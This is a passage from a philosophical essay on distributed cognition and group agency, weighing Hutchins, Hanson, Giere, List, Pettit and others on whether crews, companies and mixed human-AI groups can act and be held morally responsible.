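Hutchins draws the boundary differently, looking for places where the interaction between media suddenly becomes much less dense. Blomberg compares this with a test from the philosopher John Haugeland, in which the parts of a component exchange information intensively with each other but communicate with anything else only through narrow, well-defined channels. One such channel, a telephone line, runs through the middle of the navigation team, carrying the name of a landmark in one direction and three digits in the other. By Haugeland's test, the bridge looks more like several connected systems than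 a single one.

Clark rejects this test. He looks at whether the processes in the head have adapted, through learning and practice, to rely on information from outside. Blomberg accepts that, in principle, a crew that has served together for years might fit together that closely. But he asks whether that fit would matter without a person whose thinking it served.

### Connected to a thinker or part of one

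Adams and Aizawa think that such arguments confuse being coupled to a mind with being part of it. A thing is coupled to a mind when each affects the other. Coffee keeps a night watchman alert and changes what he notices, but it is not part of his attention. In *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, Vaesen makes the same point with the sun, which lights up everything we see but is not part of the visual system. He cites the psychologist Margaret Wilson, who wrote that a wide spread of causes is "not sufficient to drive an argument for distributed cognition".

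This defeats anyone who argues from connection alone, but Clark and Chalmers argue from the role that the notebook plays, and sunlight does nothing that resembles remembering. A critic has to explain why playing that role isn't enough. Blomberg reports that Robert Rupert argues that a group thinks only if the representations it uses are mental. The marks on a chart are conventional signs, which stand for things because people agree that they do. Rupert checks them against several well-known theories of what makes a representation mental, and they fail. But philosophers still disagree about those theories, so Otto's case remains open.

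The case for the crew is weaker than the case for Otto, because describing people by their roles leaves out so much about them. On the Palau, a chief ordered a sailor named Smith to watch the depth of the water and report when it fell below 20 fathoms. Hutchins describes Smith as a daemon, the computing term for a program that waits for a condition and then does something. Toon observes that an electronic circuit could likewise replace a phone talker, a sailor who relays messages when the listener is free. Whether a sailor or a buzzer gives the warning hardly matters for explaining how information moves, but it matters a good deal for deciding who is acting, because Smith may decide that 20 fathoms is a foolish limit and speak up at 25.

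Blomberg tentatively suggests that the case would be stronger if some states carried information for the system as a whole without representing anything to any of its members. For example, the number of bearings waiting in the log might set the pace of the whole bridge even though no sailor noticed it. An explanation that mentioned only what each sailor thought would then miss part of how the team works, and treating the team as a kind of agent might have some benefit. Blomberg gives no real example of this, and most of what Hutchins recorded was information that somebody on the bridge understood.

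### Everything that the action needs

Hanson explains the fourth step with a student who looks up a book in a library's online catalogue. He points out that the student could not have found the book without the database of holdings and the hardware and software that gave access to it. If the task needs all of them, he argues, then the agent that carries it out is the student, the database and the machinery together, which he calls an extended agency. Most people would say instead that the student does this and that the catalogue is a tool, a view Hanson calls methodological individualism.

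Hanson also gives a higher-stakes example, Eurotransplant, which allocates donated organs among several European countries. Its computers rank patients by compatibility, age, waiting time and distance from the donor, and keep a balance between the countries. People used to rank patients by their own judgement, and Hanson reports a general view that the computerised system does it better. He asks whether only the programmers and users are responsible for a ranking, or whether the databases and computers are too.

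Hanson supports his answer with evidence that the individual person is not the only possible agent. In many societies a clan answers for what one of its members does, and courts hold corporations responsible. The Sioux healer Black Elk said that a power from the outer world cured people through him. Hanson also retells Abraham Lincoln's story of a soldier who claimed to have a brave heart but "cowardly legs" that ran away with him. The story is funny because everyone knows that the soldier himself ran. The examples therefore show that people have described agents in many ways, but not that every description is equally good.

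A better point in Hanson's favour is that tools change what a person can do. A man with a gun is a far greater threat than the same man without one, so anyone who explains a shooting has to mention the gun. But something can help explain an action without being part of what acts, as hot weather can help explain a riot.

Hanson's doer also lacks most of what philosophers look for in an intentional agent. The student wants the book and has some idea of where it might be. The combination of student and catalogue has no goal except the student's, and it exists only while the search lasts. Hanson accepts this because he thinks of a doer as less like a noun than like a verb. His is a different theory of action, in which a doer is whatever was needed to carry out an action. The drawback is that such a doer can't learn from a mistake or answer a question about it, because it no longer exists by then.

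### Why not the power station as well?

The catalogue also needs electricity. If everything the search requires is part of the doer, the doer includes the power station, the miners who dug its coal and the railway that carried it.

Hanson deals with this in a note. He grants that a case of driving involves the petrol, the weather and the state of the road, but says that there are diminishing returns at some point. We can then disregard whatever makes too little difference, such as the make of the car, or never varies, such as gravity. This is sensible advice for writing an explanation, and fire investigators leave out the oxygen in the same way. But the question was what belongs to the doer, and his advice is about what we can leave out of an explanation, which includes gravity even though it is as necessary to driving as the car is.

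The philosopher Ronald Giere, who calls a navigation team a cognitive system but refuses to say that it believes anything, met the same problem with the boundaries of cognition in *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*. He discusses a cyclotron at Indiana University, which fires light ions at heavy nuclei, and regards the whole facility, including its staff, as one cognitive system. Its electricity came from a plant that burned coal from the western United States, so he asks whether the system reaches as far as Montana. He answers that it does not, because the electricity lets the machine produce results but does not affect which results it produces. The person who keeps the beam steady does affect the results, and so would a computer in Montana that processed the data and sent them back.

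This test gives sensible answers for Eurotransplant. The record of each patient's waiting time puts one patient above another, while the power supply does not, even though the ranking would stop without it.

Even so, some odd things pass the test. Giere is inclined to include anything that affects the quality of the output, even if nobody designed it to or knows about it. Toon reports that by 2012 Giere was prepared to count distant galaxies as parts of the Hubble Space Telescope's system, since their gravity can act as a lens for the light the telescope collects. A lighthouse would similarly count as part of the navigation team, because its position affects every bearing the team takes on it.

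Giere can accept this because he wants to identify systems for scientific study and does not claim that they act. Borrowing the test would not help Hanson. He included the catalogue because the search could not happen without it, but the search could not happen without the power station either. If the test excludes the power station, then being necessary is not enough to make something part of the doer, and Hanson would need another reason to include the catalogue.

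### From doing to being responsible

Hanson argues that people and things act together, and that responsibility for what they do belongs to the extended agency as a whole. He calls this view joint responsibility. He does not claim that a computer or a car is responsible by itself, because he thinks doubts about the mental qualities of machines make that claim unwise for now.

Hanson first made the case in 2008, when he treated moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility. His 2009 version gives the mind a larger role. In its central example, one man provokes a victim into chasing him into the street, and another runs the victim down with a car. Hanson agrees that only the two men knew what they were doing and could have chosen otherwise, and that moral responsibility requires such awareness and freedom. But he says these conditions are not sufficient, because nobody can be responsible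 for running the victim down unless it happens. The men and the car did it together, so he holds that the responsibility lies with all three.

A problem with this argument is that it makes the victim share responsibility for his own murder. If whatever the deed needed is part of what did it, then the victim is part of it too, because he had to be there to be run down. He also contributed by chasing his tormentor into the road, so Hanson can't set him aside as a trivial or constant factor. Hanson could reply that an extended agency contains only what its members use to reach their goal. That would exclude the victim, but then people's purposes would decide what belongs to the agency, and Hanson would be back to describing people who use tools.

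Giere (2008) raised a more general objection in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*, a reply to the 2008 version. He argued that even someone who judges morality by consequences has no reason to hold an object responsible just because the outcome depended on it. He added that there are good reasons not to, some evolutionary and some contemporary.

Hanson answers several other objections, including that we don't punish cars or computers. He replies that a court decides whether the accused is guilty before it considers a sentence, so punishment can't be what makes someone responsible. We also reward and punish creatures that we don't hold responsible, such as laboratory rats, pets and small children. He suggests that some penalties are aimed at a combination of person and machine, as when a court suspends a driving licence and so separates the driver from the car.

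The first of these replies succeeds against anyone who defines responsibility by who gets punished. It does not refute the view that being responsible means deserving praise or blame, because a guilty verdict is partly a finding about what someone deserves. The driving licence is a poor example of a joint penalty, because the driver loses something he values while his wife may still drive the car.

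Hanson gives a parallel argument about intention. We can wish to jump across the Grand Canyon but can't intend to, because we can intend only what we have a reasonable chance of doing. Nobody can walk a tightrope without a rope, so he concludes that the intention to walk it belongs to the walker and the rope together, although only the walker has a will. But a commuter can't intend to catch the 8.15 train unless there is one, and we don't conclude that the train shares the intention. The world around a person affects what they can intend, but the person is still the one who intends it.

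The last objection grants that the car is causally responsible, as a storm is for a wreck, but holds that only the people are morally responsible. Hanson replies that this requires us to separate what each part did, which may be impossible with machines that learn. He describes Tierra, a program in which digital creatures copied themselves and competed for computing time. Parasites appeared, then hosts immune to them, then parasites that overcame the immunity, and the biologist who wrote the program could not predict any of it. Hanson argues that if a system like Eurotransplant learned this way, nobody could work out who or what had contributed which part of a decision, and we could only hold the whole responsible.

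Hanson has a good reply to the objection that this is a practical difficulty about evidence. Genes, childhood, training and passing impulses all shape what a person does, and nobody can disentangle these either, so we hold the whole person responsible. But the comparison holds only if the arrangement resembles a person in the ways that matter for blame. We treat a person as a whole because they can consider reasons, answer for what they did and behave differently next time. An organisation such as Eurotransplant may be able to do these things through its staff and rules, but being hard to take apart does not show that it can, since a weather system is also hard to take apart. Some responsibility is also easy to locate in such a case, because someone chose to let a program whose output nobody could predict rank patients.

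Hanson also thinks his view explains why some responsibilities are heavier than others. He imagines a girl who learns to ride a bicycle, then to drive, and later becomes president with the power to order a nuclear attack. She is the same person throughout, he says, so the growing responsibility must come from three different combinations of woman and machine. A simpler explanation is that the same person has to take more care as the harm she can do increases.

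### Shared cognition, human agency

Giere agrees with much of the account that Hanson starts from. The Hubble telescope's images depend on detectors, computers on board and on the ground, relay satellites and a large staff, and Giere regards all of these as one distributed cognitive system. He says that asking who is gathering the data at the cyclotron is a badly framed question, because the whole facility gathers them.

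But Giere (2006), in *The Role of Agency in Distributed Cognitive Systems*, argues that the people in such a system are its only sources of agency. In *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition* (2003), he writes that the agency involved "remains simply human agency as ordinarily conceived". In *The Problem of Agency in Scientific Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Giere (2004) treats the issue as one of how best to develop a theory of such systems, not as a discovery about telescopes. He holds that we can understand the importance of these systems perfectly well while restricting agency to people. He thinks of them as hybrids of artifacts and ordinary humans more than as unified wholes.

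Giere wants to avoid the kind of conclusion that the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina reached when she studied physics experiments at the CERN laboratory. These experiments involve hundreds of people over several years, and she concluded that no individual produces the knowledge. Since she assumed that somebody or something must have it, she attributed it to the experiment itself, and went on to write that experiments have "a sort of consciousness". Giere suggests that we can simply say that the experiments indicate a certain result. Individual people can then come to know that result in the ordinary way, so there is no need for a special knower.

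This is possible because Giere uses "cognitive" as a technical term for any system whose output is something like a belief, a piece of knowledge or a representation. Toon complains that we learn very little from so broad a term about the process that produces the output. He is thinking of disputes about the sociology of science, but his complaint also applies to agency. A crew and its instruments are plainly a cognitive system in Giere's sense, but that gives us no more reason to think that they act than to think that a galaxy does.

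Vaesen attacks from the other side and argues that Giere has no right to the word "distributed". In distributed cognition as Hutchins conceived it, Vaesen says, people and artifacts count equally as parts that transform representations, and no one part does the job of the whole. The parts of a watch do not each tell the time. Vaesen divides the production of knowledge with the Hubble telescope into four steps:

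capture data → send them to Earth → make them readable → turn them into knowledge

If only people can have knowledge, as Giere insists, then the last step happens inside a scientist. But turning data into knowledge is also the job that Giere gives to the whole system. So one part does the job of the whole, and the other three steps are no longer parts of it. Vaesen concludes that there are really two systems:

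(capture data → send them to Earth → make them readable) → (turn them into knowledge)

In the traditional picture, which Giere wanted to replace, the telescope supplies evidence and a person does the thinking. Vaesen says that if this picture and Giere's are equally good, we should keep the one we already have, so he does not need to prove that the traditional one is better.

Giere (2011) replies in *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound* that Vaesen misinterprets the parity principle, which Giere himself rejects anyway. He sees no reason why a distributed cognitive system must itself know or believe anything. In his view, scientific cognition centres on people but extends beyond them.

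Vaesen's argument also has a weak point. The last step yields the same kind of product as the whole process but starts from something different. A bakery turns flour into bread and its oven turns dough into bread, but that does not make the mixing bowl part of a separate business. Vaesen adds that the telescope and the scientist could each work without the other. The same is true of a bearing taker and a plotter, who could serve on different ships, yet Vaesen treats the team they belong to as a model of distributed cognition. Giere can therefore keep his single system. But whether it is a single system matters little, because both men attribute the knowledge to the scientists, and the same people would be answerable for a false claim about a galaxy on either description.

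### People extended by their tools

An agent can be a lone person with tools, a crew that acts as one, or something in between: a person whose tools have become part of how they think and decide. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) examine this third possibility in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* for devices that use machine learning, which they call AI-extenders. One example is a taxi driver who has learned a city entirely through a navigation app and would be lost without it.

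They distinguish an extended agent, written A[E], from a collective agent, written A+E. An extended agent is a person A whose capacities are altered by a device E. The device has no autonomy, so it is not an independent partner. To be a moral agent, someone must be able to make free choices, deliberate about what they ought to do in light of moral reasons, and act on the result. A device can strengthen or weaken any of these abilities.

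The cases are thought experiments, though some of the technology exists. Riku cannot read other people's emotions and often does not notice when he has upset someone. A helmet that detects emotions from faces and voices lets him take those feelings into account, so it becomes fair to hold him responsible in situations where it was not before. Reko lets an assistant on his phone plan his days, until he feels that the device is making his choices and that he no longer controls them. If he has lost that control, he is less responsible than he was.

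Telakivi and colleagues notice that we readily say Riku and his helmet make up a moral agent, but describe Reko as an agent whom a device has suppressed. They explain this difference by separating what makes up a cognitive process from what makes up an agent. If the agent consists of whatever provides the capacities for moral agency, the helmet is part of it and the assistant is not. The awkward consequence is that a device would be part of the agent only while it was doing some good. We don't treat brains like that, since a failing memory is still part of the person.

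The cases are still convincing even if that explanation is wrong. We need to know how much control Reko had and whether he understood the risk when he started using the assistant, regardless of whether we count it as part of him or as an outside influence. The same questions apply to a pilot who relies on an autopilot. On this approach, a machine can affect how much blame a person deserves without being to blame itself.

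In *Extended cognition, personal responsibility, and relational autonomy*, Cash (2010) draws on feminist philosophers who argue that people become autonomous, or fail to, through their relationships and social surroundings. If a person's reasons for acting lie partly outside the person, he suggests, it may be best to ascribe those reasons to a wider entity that includes the person. He regards thought and responsibility as primarily communal and treats the individual kind as a special case. Nobody learns to deliberate alone, but this dependence does not by itself make a person's later thoughts communal. A child depends on its parents to learn to speak, and still goes on to say things that are its own.

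### Which steps hold

The fieldwork supports the first step, that crews and instruments process information together. Even if the parity principle is true of Otto, it does not show that several sailors are one thinker. The crew is a cognitive system in Giere's technical sense, and anyone may call it one as long as they don't treat it as having beliefs and aims.

The fourth step fails as Hanson states it. If everything necessary for an action were part of the doer, a murder victim would be part of the murderer, and a power station would be part of whoever acts using its electricity. The sixth step is close to common sense, provided that the doer is the kind of thing that can understand what it does, which excludes a dog that steals food. Since Hanson has not shown that the crew and its instruments are a single doer, he has not shown that they are responsible as one.

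His conclusion could still be true for other reasons. Corporations are his best example, and the case for treating a corporation as an agent depends on whether it has goals and a view of the world that guide what it does, not on counting everything it needs, such as electricity. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit require roughly the same of a group agent.

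## Whether a crew and its machines can be a group agent

A company can sign a contract, change its plans when sales fall and carry on after its founders have died. Because of such abilities, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that some organised groups are agents distinct from their members. Hanson included in the doer everything that an action needs, so he could not exclude the power station. List and Pettit instead ask what any agent must be able to do, and then whether a group can do it.

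### Three conditions for an agent

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, extends the theory to machines. He uses the usual three conditions for an intentional agent: it represents how things are, has goals, and can act on its surroundings in line with both. A robot might meet them, since none requires a brain or consciousness. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, describes a simple robot that finds fallen bottles on a table and stands them up, adjusting its movements to each bottle's size, shape and distance. A sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, but Pettit doesn't count it as an agent because it copes with so little variation.

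It is less obvious that a group can have goals or representations. "Microsoft wants higher profits" may be shorthand for what its managers want. List replies that we can't make sense of what some groups do without treating them as agents. Economists explain what a firm does by its pursuit of profit, and political scientists have modelled the Cold War as a game between two players, the United States and the Soviet Union. List also argues that if we need to ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to believe it has that property. Physicists have the same kind of reason to believe in electromagnetic fields. The reason is only provisional because a better theory might do without group agents. The argument doesn't apply to the pedestrians on a street, since treating them as one agent would explain nothing.

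Hollnagel and Woods called it practical to describe a joint system as having a purpose, but List's three conditions require more than that. The philosopher Daniel Dennett would consider it nearly enough, because he counts anything as an agent if treating it as one lets us usefully predict a great deal of its behaviour. List takes successful prediction only as evidence that the three conditions hold, so a crew and its machines might be easy to describe as one agent without being one.

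### People who act together

People can also achieve something together without forming an agent. In Pettit's example, strangers on a beach see a child in danger in the water. Nobody can or will attempt a rescue alone, so they form a chain and pull the child out. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, explains such cases by a shared intention, which is a pattern of connected intentions in individual people and requires no group mind. Roughly, two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it together, partly because the other intends this too. Each must also intend that they do it by plans that fit together, which rules out one insisting on red and the other on blue, and all this must be common knowledge between them.

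The strangers share an intention, but Pettit denies that they are a group agent. If there had been a life raft on the beach, or if the strangers had been hiking and the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff, we could guess what such helpful people would do, but the way the group is organised would not determine it. A company or a club has procedures for making plans, and these usually determine how it would respond to a new situation, even after some members have left.

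Whether a machine could hold its part of a shared intention depends partly on what an intention is. For Bratman, an intention is much like a plan. It settles what someone will do, guides the search for means and rules out conflicting actions. A machine might have a state that does these jobs, but to share an intention it would also have to represent its partner's plan and keep its own plan compatible with it. A ship's autopilot does not do this, because it holds the set heading whatever the officer of the watch is planning. An AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks without fresh instructions at each step, might detect that a colleague has moved a delivery date and rebook the lorry to match. Someone who defines intentions by their function could accept this as a modest example of sharing an intention, but someone who thinks that intentions require awareness would not accept it.

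Smooth cooperation is poor evidence of whether a crew and its machine share an intention. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, reports research by the psychologist Michael Tomasello on chimpanzees that hunt monkeys. The chimpanzees coordinate their positions, but after a catch each tries to grab all the meat, and Tomasello concludes that each was hunting for itself. Changing the plan halfway through the job is a better test of a machine. A machine that shares the intention should adjust its part to fit the new plan, while one that was only following its instructions will carry on as before.

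### What Pettit requires of a group

Pettit's account of group agency has five elements:

1. The group pursues its goals flexibly, across varied situations.
2. Its members go along with the parts that they and others have to play.
3. They authorise a voice that lays down what the group wants and believes.
4. They construct this voice through a procedure, unless they simply adopt one person's.
5. The group can make commitments and honour them.

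Going along, which Pettit calls acquiescence, requires less than a shared intention. A factory worker may care only about the wage, and may have taken the job to avoid starvation. But she knows that her work contributes to what the company does, and Pettit thinks we would hardly call her a member if she didn't foresee even that. He contrasts human groups with a beehive, where the bees' largely automatic behaviour together looks like the behaviour of a single animal.

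Pettit, following the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, suggests that the simplest way for a group to have one voice is to let a single person speak for it. The members let this spokesperson decide what the group should want and believe, and they act accordingly. But Pettit warns that such a group may really be one individual with many helpers, who pursue that individual's goals according to that individual's beliefs. If a captain alone decides what a ship or aircraft does, it is doubtful that the crew forms an agent in addition to the captain.

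Pettit explains commitment as giving up excuses. Suppose a man tells a friend that he plans to go to a meeting and then stays at home. If he was only reporting his plan, he can say that he misjudged his own mind or that he changed it. Someone who avows an attitude gives up the first excuse, and someone who pledges an intention gives up both. A group can't use the first excuse, because an intention becomes the group's when its authorised voice declares it. The group can give up the second by staking its reputation on keeping its word. When the head of a company promises to look into a complaint, the customer can hold the company to the promise even if a different person is in charge a month later.

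Pettit says that, strictly, a group could be an agent with only the first four elements. But a group that has them will also be able to commit itself, and it will rarely succeed in dealing with customers, creditors or other groups unless it does. This fifth element is also the greatest difference between group agents and Hanson's extended agencies. A student and a library catalogue stop being an extended agency when the search ends, so no agency remains that could keep a promise.

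### Two officers and a classifier

A group that decides every question by majority vote can end up with contradictory views. Suppose that two officers and a classifier, a program that sorts what its sensors detect into categories, decide together whether a ship should turn. They have agreed to turn if two claims are both true: that the light ahead is on another ship, and that the light is on a collision course. Otherwise they will hold their course.

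| | P | Q | Turn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officer two | Yes | No | No |
| Classifier | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each voter follows the rule that the ship must turn if P and Q are both true, but a majority accepts P, a majority accepts Q, and a majority votes against turning. The crew cannot act on all three results without breaking the rule. If the rule said to turn *only* if both were true, there would be no contradiction, because the ship could hold its course even when both were true.

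The three could vote only on P and Q and let the rule decide the rest. The ship would then turn, although two of the three members oppose turning. They could instead vote only on whether to turn. The ship would then hold its course, but the group would have no view about the light, and it may need one for its next decision. Pettit suggests a straw vote, in which the members vote on one question at a time, compare each result with the earlier ones and, if they conflict, discuss which to give up. If nobody will give way, they fail as a group agent.

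In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. Under fairly modest conditions, any procedure that settles each question only by the members' views on that question can lead to a contradiction. So to stay consistent, a group must sometimes adopt a position that most of its members reject.

The group may even adopt a position that all its members reject. Suppose the officers and the classifier add a third claim, R, that there is room to turn, and each of the three members rejects a different claim. All of them conclude that the ship should hold its course. But each claim has two votes out of three, so if they vote on the claims and follow the rule, the ship turns. Anyone who asked the members one by one whether to turn would predict the opposite of what the group does. The members' views still determine the result, but only through their votes on all the claims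 and the procedure that combines them.

We can learn little from the paradox about whether the classifier is a member, because the results would be the same if coin flips had produced the same answers in the third row. A real classifier might also give no answer about turning, and the "no" in its last column would then only follow from the rule and its other two answers.

After the straw vote, either officer can listen to the other's reasons and then change or defend a vote. A simple classifier can only run again on new data, so the officers have to resolve the conflict themselves. An AI system that could weigh the conflict and defend or withdraw its answer would help form the group's position in a way that a coin could not.

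### The case against group agents

Spiegel doubts that group agents exist. In her view, individuals synchronise their intentions, and talk of what "Russia" or "Facebook" wants is shorthand for what many people do. She compares List and Pettit's theory with thermodynamics, which describes a gas more simply than statistical mechanics does, though physicists can derive the laws of thermodynamics from the behaviour of the particles. She argues that a simpler description gives us no reason to believe in an extra entity.

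The comparison supports her view less than it seems to. Physicists explain temperature by the motion of particles without concluding that nothing has a temperature. A group's goals could likewise be real even if they depend entirely on what its organised members do. List and Pettit hold much the same view, since they too reject any mysterious group force.

Spiegel has a better objection to the use they make of the voting paradox. She says that when a vote ends in contradiction, we can conclude that the group has failed to form, or we can relax the conditions until the vote gives a result that most members would accept. The mathematics doesn't require a group mind. This is right, since three people who vote once and go home are not an agent, whatever the result. But some groups adopt a procedure that avoids contradictions and then act on its results for years. For these groups, the question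 is whether we can explain what they do equally well without treating them as agents. Spiegel thinks we can't rule out that AI-assisted research will increasingly make this possible. If that happens, List's first premise will fail for more and more groups, but economists and political scientists still talk about firms and states.

### Four cases

The conditions give different answers for the arrangements of people and machines that writers on the subject usually discuss.

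| | Represents how things are | Has goals | Acts flexibly on both | Makes and honours commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation team | Yes, on the chart and in the log | Set by the ship | Yes, within one task | Hardly |
| Cockpit | Yes, on displays and in the pilots' minds | Mostly set by the airline | Yes, during a flight | A few, to air traffic control |
| Eurotransplant | Yes, in its patient records | Yes | Yes, through its staff and rules | Yes, to the countries it serves |
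| Company that uses AI agents | Yes, in its accounts and plans | Yes | Yes | Yes, by contract |

The navigation team is more flexible than the strangers on the beach. When the gyrocompass failed, the team found a new way to divide the work. But no one dictated the new arrangement, and Hutchins could explain it by how each sailor adjusted his own part of the job. This explanation doesn't require the team to want or believe anything, so List's argument gives no reason to call the team an agent. The team is better seen as part of a larger group, the ship's company or the navy, which has procedures for setting goals and making promises.

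The cockpit is a borderline case. The crew can deal with bad weather or a failed engine, and when a pilot accepts an instruction from air traffic control, the controller relies on the aircraft to follow it. But the captain has final authority, so Pettit's doubt about groups with a single spokesperson applies here too, and most of the procedures come from the airline. The autopilot has a target speed and responds to changes, so it may meet the three conditions in the minimal way that the bottle robot does. Even then, it would be a simple agent that the pilots use, and the two pilots and the autopilot would not yet form a larger agent.

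Eurotransplant, as an organisation, meets the conditions for being a group agent. Hanson asked whether its computers share responsibility for a ranking, but the organisation's status as an agent doesn't depend on the answer. People used to rank the patients themselves, and the organisation could have met the same conditions with paper files. The ranking program's output affects who receives an organ, but that isn't enough to make the program an agent by itself.

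Of the four cases, a company is the clearest group agent, and it would be one even without AI. Its AI agents may each meet List's conditions too, if they pursue goals flexibly on the basis of what they represent. Even then, the company might merely use them, and it is a mixed group only if it is partly made up of them.

### Tool, procedure or member

A machine is a tool when a person uses it to do a job or reach a judgement and remains free to ignore it. List suggests that some of the weaker AI systems might be best viewed as "advanced tools". A machine is part of a group's procedure when the group's rules give its output a fixed effect on what the group decides, whoever is on duty. Eurotransplant's ranking program is an example, and so is a coin that a committee tosses to break ties. The same classifier is a tool if the officers consult it and then vote, but part of the procedure if they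 have agreed to count its answer as a third vote.

It is harder to say what would make a machine a member. On Pettit's account, a member has to understand, at least dimly, that what it does contributes to what the group does. A classifier that labels lights has no representation of the group, so it can't acquiesce in what the group does. An AI agent that works from a description of the company, its own role and its colleagues' roles comes closer, but the earlier dispute arises again over whether it understands this description or merely processes it.

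Another approach does not require a member to understand anything. *(AI)gential Replacement*, a paper in progress whose abstract appears on the same website as *AI Declaration*, argues that an AI system without consciousness can be a member if it occupies an "agential role", which carries the power to make decisions or commitments that count as the group's own. If a bank lets an AI system approve loans, the system's approval is the bank's approval, just as a loan officer's would be. This criterion is meant to avoid counting even simple artifacts as members because they contribute to a group's work, and to avoid concluding that an organisation run largely by AI has hardly any members.

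An account that counts some machines as members of a group agent has to exclude simple artifacts. A ticket machine at a station commits the railway to carry whoever has paid, but few people would call it a member of the railway company. One possible reason is that it has no discretion, because the company decided in advance what it would sell and at what price. Discretion comes in degrees, however, and a loan program that applies a fixed formula has little more of it than the ticket machine. Whether a system is a member or only a procedure therefore depends partly on its job and partly on how much discretion it has.

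*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) rejects the idea that AI systems are members of an organisation. It compares them to the organisation's "muscles, sinews and ligaments", which increase what its people can do but take no share of their responsibility. One of its reasons is that digital systems are too impermanent, and too entangled with the large companies behind them, for anyone to persuade or deter them as they could a colleague. This is a good reason not to hold a machine responsible for a decision, but less clearly a reason to deny that it takes part in making one, since a group might have members who share in its decisions but are not to blame for them.

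### When a group deserves blame

An agent need not be blameworthy, as the dog that steals a sausage shows. List proposes three further conditions for anything that is fit to be held responsible:

- Moral agency: it can judge which of its choices are right or wrong, and respond to those judgements.
- Knowledge: it has the information it needs to make such judgements, or reasonable access to it.
- Control: it can choose between its options.

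List thinks a well-organised company can meet these conditions. Its ethics committee may judge a practice wrong, and its managers can then stop it. Outsiders can challenge the company with moral arguments and get a reasoned answer. For List, it matters only that the company as a whole responds to reasons, however it is organised to do so. This is his reply to a sceptic who might object that only the people inside the company understand the arguments.

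One reason for wanting to blame a group is that the blame its members deserve may not add up to enough for the harm done. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran the ferry, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the disaster. Philosophers call this shortfall a responsibility gap. In the example with three claims, every voter opposed turning. If the ship turns and hits a rock, it would be odd to blame any of them for the decision, though one might blame whoever chose the voting procedure.

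*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes a result by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees about decisions of this kind. Any procedure that leaves no responsibility gap and does not fragment responsibility among different people must be a dictatorship, in which one person determines the outcome. A navy that puts a captain in charge has someone who answers for every decision, but to that extent it gives up the features that would make the ship's company a group agent with its own view.

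List allows a group or machine to fill a responsibility gap only if it meets the three conditions. He points out that a hurricane can do enormous damage for which no person is responsible, and people do not hold the hurricane responsible either. When a group does meet the conditions, its members are also responsible to the extent that they knowingly carried out the action, authorised it or designed the organisation that led to it.

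Spiegel objects that blaming the group may hurt the wrong people. US regulators fined Facebook about five billion dollars for privacy violations, mainly over the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The fine may hurt an employee who loses her job or an investor who loses money, even if neither knew about the violations. This is a serious objection to some penalties, but it doesn't show that there is no group to blame, just as the harm that a father's fine does to his children doesn't show that he is innocent.

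### Machines that cannot be blamed

Few philosophers think that present machines meet List's conditions. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) says it is unlikely that any AI technology is yet a moral agent, and that the moral agency of non-human collectives is still controversial. List sees no obstacle in principle to a machine that makes moral judgements and acts on them, but two Helsinki philosophers, Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, disagree.

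Hakli and Mäkelä's *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* describes a standard view on which adult human beings are responsible for their actions but animals, robots and collectives are not. Their later paper, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), argues that a robot could have every ability that moral agency requires and still not be responsible, because of its history. The argument relies on the philosopher Alfred Mele's account of autonomy. In one of Mele's examples, brainwashers secretly give an easy-going philosopher the values of an obsessively hard-working colleague. The two now think alike, but only the colleague is autonomous, because she acquired her values in the ordinary way. A robot's values come from its engineers, so Hakli and Mäkelä argue that it lacks autonomy, as the brainwashed philosopher does. They also argue that people and robots cannot form a morally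 responsible collective.

People don't choose their upbringing either, but they usually grow up able to question what their parents taught them, an ability that brainwashing bypasses. The argument is therefore strongest against machines whose designers fix their goals in detail, and weaker against machines that could examine and revise their goals.

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, makes a similar argument about machines but draws a different conclusion about groups. He compares design to covert manipulation, but concedes that a machine might be responsible if its design left it enough freedom. A company also has designers, who set its purpose and structure, yet he thinks it can be responsible because its choices still depend on the free choices of the people in it. On this view, each decision a company hands to a machine weakens the case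 for holding the company responsible. The company also takes on outside values, because the firm that built its AI agents set some of their priorities.

### Whether people can bring moral understanding to bear

The most direct treatment of mixed groups is *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* (2024), by the Oxford philosopher David Storrs-Fox. He accepts that groups can be culpable, and suggests that Boeing is plausibly culpable for deceiving a regulator about the 737 MAX. He imagines a future Boeing in which AI agents do many of the jobs of engineers, managers and quality inspectors. Such a company could still understand moral matters through the people who remain. But Storrs-Fox holds that an agent is culpable for an action only if it could apply its moral understanding to that action, and that a mixed group can do this only if people play an appropriate part in bringing the action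 about.

Suppose an AI inspector approves a badly fitted aircraft door. The company can bring moral understanding to bear on the approval if an engineer reads the inspection reports and can stop the aircraft from leaving. If nobody sees the reports and the aircraft flies the same day, the company can't do this, even if its board members are thoughtful, and on Storrs-Fox's view it would not be culpable for approving the door.

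A company may not escape blame by keeping people away from awkward decisions. Someone decided to do without the engineer, and the company could bring moral understanding to that choice. We blame a drunk driver who could no longer judge the road, because he could judge whether to start drinking before he drove. The company may similarly deserve blame for how it arranged its inspections, even if not for each approval. Storrs-Fox concludes that regulators and managers should make sure that mixed groups have people in the right places.

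One could avoid the problem by treating the people in a mixed group as a smaller group agent and blaming only that agent. Storrs-Fox answers that the people may not form such an agent. The left-handed employees of a university don't form one, because only the university as a whole coordinates them, and replacing all their right-handed colleagues with AI agents would not change that. This argument is convincing where people and machines are mixed throughout an organisation, but less so where the people sit on a board that meets, votes and directs the machines, since the board may well be an agent itself.

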